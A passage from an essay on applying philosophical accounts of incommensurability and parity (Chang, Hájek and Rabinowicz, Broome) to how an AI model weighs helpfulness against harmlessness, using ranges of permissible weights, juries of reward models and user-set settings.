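| 0.45 | 0.525 | 0.548 | 0.620 |
| 5/9 (about 0.556) | 0.578 | 0.606 | 0.578 |
| 0.65 | 0.625 | 0.658 | 0.540 |

At a weight of exactly 5/9, P and Q tie, and the same improvement breaks the tie, so a system using only that weight treats them as equal, while one using the whole range treats them as incommensurable. A larger improvement would make P better across the whole range. If P scored 0.9 and 0.4, its threshold would be about 0.444, just below the range, and every permissible weight would favour it.

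The size of the set of permissible weights determines how many pairs of responses the system can rank. If the set contains one weight, every pair has a ranking. If it contains every weight from 0 to 1, the rule becomes Pareto dominance. Only one objective counts at a weight of 0 or 1, so a response that is at least as good at every weight must be at least as good on both objectives. The converse also holds, because every weight in between averages the two objectives. Most sets fall between these extremes. They can rank preventing a catastrophe above a piece of cake, which Pareto dominance can't, and still leave P and Q unranked.

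The rule needs little extra computation because the system only has to compare the totals at 0.45 and 0.65. The gap between two weighted sums is linear in w, so a response that leads at both ends of the range leads throughout.

The idea has a firm mathematical basis. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) studied preferences over lotteries, which are options that give various outcomes with known probabilities. They dropped completeness, the assumption that any two options can be compared, but kept the other standard assumptions, such as transitivity. They proved that any such preference corresponds to a set of utility functions, where one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected value. A set of permissible weights is a simple case in which each function is a weighted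 sum.

In *Degrees of Commensurability and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Hájek and Rabinowicz (2022) give the philosophical interpretation. Two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. They compare the permissible rankings to jurors, who may all be in one person's mind. Their account also allows for degrees of commensurability, which fits the example. P beats Q over about 47% of the permissible range and the improved P beats Q over about 62%, so the improvement brings P closer to being better than Q, though it is still not better.

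Wang bases his proposal on the jury. An AI system would contain several reward models with slightly different weights, which act as jurors. When they all pick the same option, the system has a preference, and when they disagree, it reports a hard choice. Wang presents this as a concept and hasn't tested it. The proposal also narrows his original claim, because each juror is an ordinary optimiser. The obstacle is relying on one complete ranking, which a system made of optimisers can avoid.

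A developer who used a range of weights would have to set its limits as exactly as a single weight, and moving them can change the result. If the upper limit were 0.55 instead of 0.65, every permissible weight would favour Q and the choice would no longer count as hard. The rule also counts trivial choices as hard. A response scoring 0.501 and 0.499 is unranked against one scoring 0.5 on both, because the first leads only when w is above 0.5. Two responses count as equal only if all their scores are identical.

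With more than two responses, the way jurors vote also matters. Suppose a schedule scores (1, 0), a warning (0, 1) and general advice (0.48, 0.48). If jurors compare the responses in pairs, none beats another at every permissible weight, so all three remain available. If each juror names only its favourite, the general advice is eliminated, because no weight gives it the highest total. A developer who wants balanced responses to remain available would have to use pairwise comparisons.

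### Ignorance and vagueness

Some philosophers accept that people make these judgments but deny that the options are incommensurable. One explanation is that one of Raz's careers is better, or they are exactly equal, and the person can't tell which. Chang replies with cases in which a person's own judgment settles the matter. Someone who has tasted both the sorbet and the pie has all the evidence about which tastes better to them, and may still find neither better even after cream has clearly improved the pie. This reply is persuasive for desserts but less so for sleeping tablets, because someone choosing between a schedule and a referral doesn't know how their withdrawal will go. However, Chang claims only that ignorance can't explain every hard choice.

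The other explanation is vagueness. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and "better" may have borderline cases too. One career would then be better than, worse than or equal to the other, but it would be indeterminate which. John Broome argues that vagueness and incommensurability can't coexist, and that since vagueness undeniably exists, incommensurability doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports many counterexamples to the principle his argument depends on, which makes his conclusion doubtful. The weaker claim that some apparently incommensurable options are borderline cases is harder to dismiss, and the small-improvement test doesn't rule it out.

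Each weight from 0.45 to 0.65 could be a guess at the one correct weight, a way of making "better" precise, or a preference that a reasonable person may have. P and Q are unranked in every case, and the mathematics can't show which account is right. But the accounts call for different responses. If the user doesn't know the correct weight, more information could shrink the range. If "better" is vague, someone can stipulate a sharper meaning. If it is reasonable to prefer either one, further facts won't help, and the user has to decide. For this reason Wang distinguishes his proposal from robust optimisation, which also uses sets of weights but assumes that one of them is correct.

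On each account, a saved setting of 60% is more exact than what the user knows or values, but only the last implies that there was no right number for the user to find.

### A setting as a commitment

Chang's theory suggests a defence of user-set weights. She argues that when the reasons the world supplies leave two options on a par, a person can create a new reason by committing to some feature of one of them. Someone choosing between philosophy and law can commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, and may then have most reason to choose philosophy. Another person could commit to financial security and have most reason to become a lawyer. Similarly, a user who sets helpfulness to 60% might be deciding what to stand for rather than reporting a weight that existed beforehand. If so, the lack of a correct weight beforehand is not an objection to their choice.

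The defence works for settings inside the permissible range. A weight of 0.6 picks P over Q, and it never overturns a ranking on which the whole range agrees. A setting outside the range can overturn one. Suppose another response scores 0.6 and 0.3. Q beats it at every weight below about 0.714, which covers the whole permissible range, but a user who sets the weight to 0.9 gets the other response. Chang thinks that commitments work only within the limits set by other reasons, so this setting wouldn't count as legitimate. A system could let users move freely inside the range and warn them when they leave it.

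Many weight settings are not commitments. Chang distinguishes committing from drifting, which means choosing an option without putting oneself behind it, as when someone becomes a lawyer because it is the easiest course. Drifting isn't irrational, since neither option was better. A user who never changes the default has at most drifted into the balance the developer chose. An inferred weight isn't a commitment either, however accurate, because in Chang's account a commitment depends entirely on the person's own will.

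Timing is a further obstacle. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, proposes that a machine should recognise a hard choice and then, in a line that Wang quotes, "halt its processing and await human input". With a saved setting, the user instead picks a number in advance, perhaps with dinner recipes in mind, and the system later applies it to sleeping tablets without flagging that the choice was hard. Commitment is easier to attribute to someone who has seen the schedule and the warning, learned that neither is better, and chosen completeness.

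A system could combine the two approaches by using a range of weights, asking the user only when the range leaves a choice open, and storing the answer. If the user picks P over Q, the system removes the weights below 0.556. But the user may not mean every pick as a commitment, so the system should check before it narrows the range for later conversations.

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, draws a more restrictive lesson from Chang's earlier work. Machine learning requires a single objective to optimise, and he argues that parity therefore limits what machines should decide. His example is fairness, which has several competing definitions. He thinks some are on a par, so people must commit to one before a system can apply it. The same is true of an objective such as harmlessness. Chang is more hopeful, because she treats the limit as a reason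 to redesign the systems.

### When the assistant has to answer

A chatbot that stopped to ask its user about every unranked pair would be tiresome, and in some systems stopping is dangerous. A self-driving car can't hand each close decision about risk to its passenger. Wang therefore rejects the idea that people should always step in, and lists two alternatives. The system could pick arbitrarily, or it could resolve the choice by revising its own objectives, as people sometimes do when they deliberate. He thinks no known technology revises its objectives the way people do, and he is unsure that anyone should build one that does, since it may drift away from what its users want.

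Chang thinks parity between two options never in itself makes it permissible to choose by tossing a coin, although an outside reason, such as lack of time, might. Wang disagrees about small choices. He sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona, but thinks it would be unfitting for Sartre's student. Wang's view seems right for chatbots too, because users would barely notice the difference between the two responses in most unranked pairs.

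A system could use the same range of weights to decide when to ask the user. Picking P when the weight should have been 0.45 loses 0.095 points, and picking Q when it should have been 0.65 loses 0.085. For the near-identical pair, with scores of 0.501 and 0.499 against 0.5 and 0.5, the largest possible loss is 0.0003. A developer could have the system pick freely when the largest possible loss is below some threshold and ask when it is above, but someone would have to choose the threshold.

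Unlike Sartre's student, a language model can sometimes avoid the choice by writing another response. If the new response scores 0.8 on both objectives, every permissible weight ranks it at least as high as P and Q. For the sleeping tablets, such a response might give the tapering schedule, explain the danger of stopping suddenly, and say when to call a doctor. The difficulty returns when the assistant has to act instead of advise. With one week and one budget, it can't book both Lisbon and Barcelona. If the two trips are incommensurable for the traveller, the assistant can ask them to choose, or it can pick one and tell them that it could as reasonably have picked the other.
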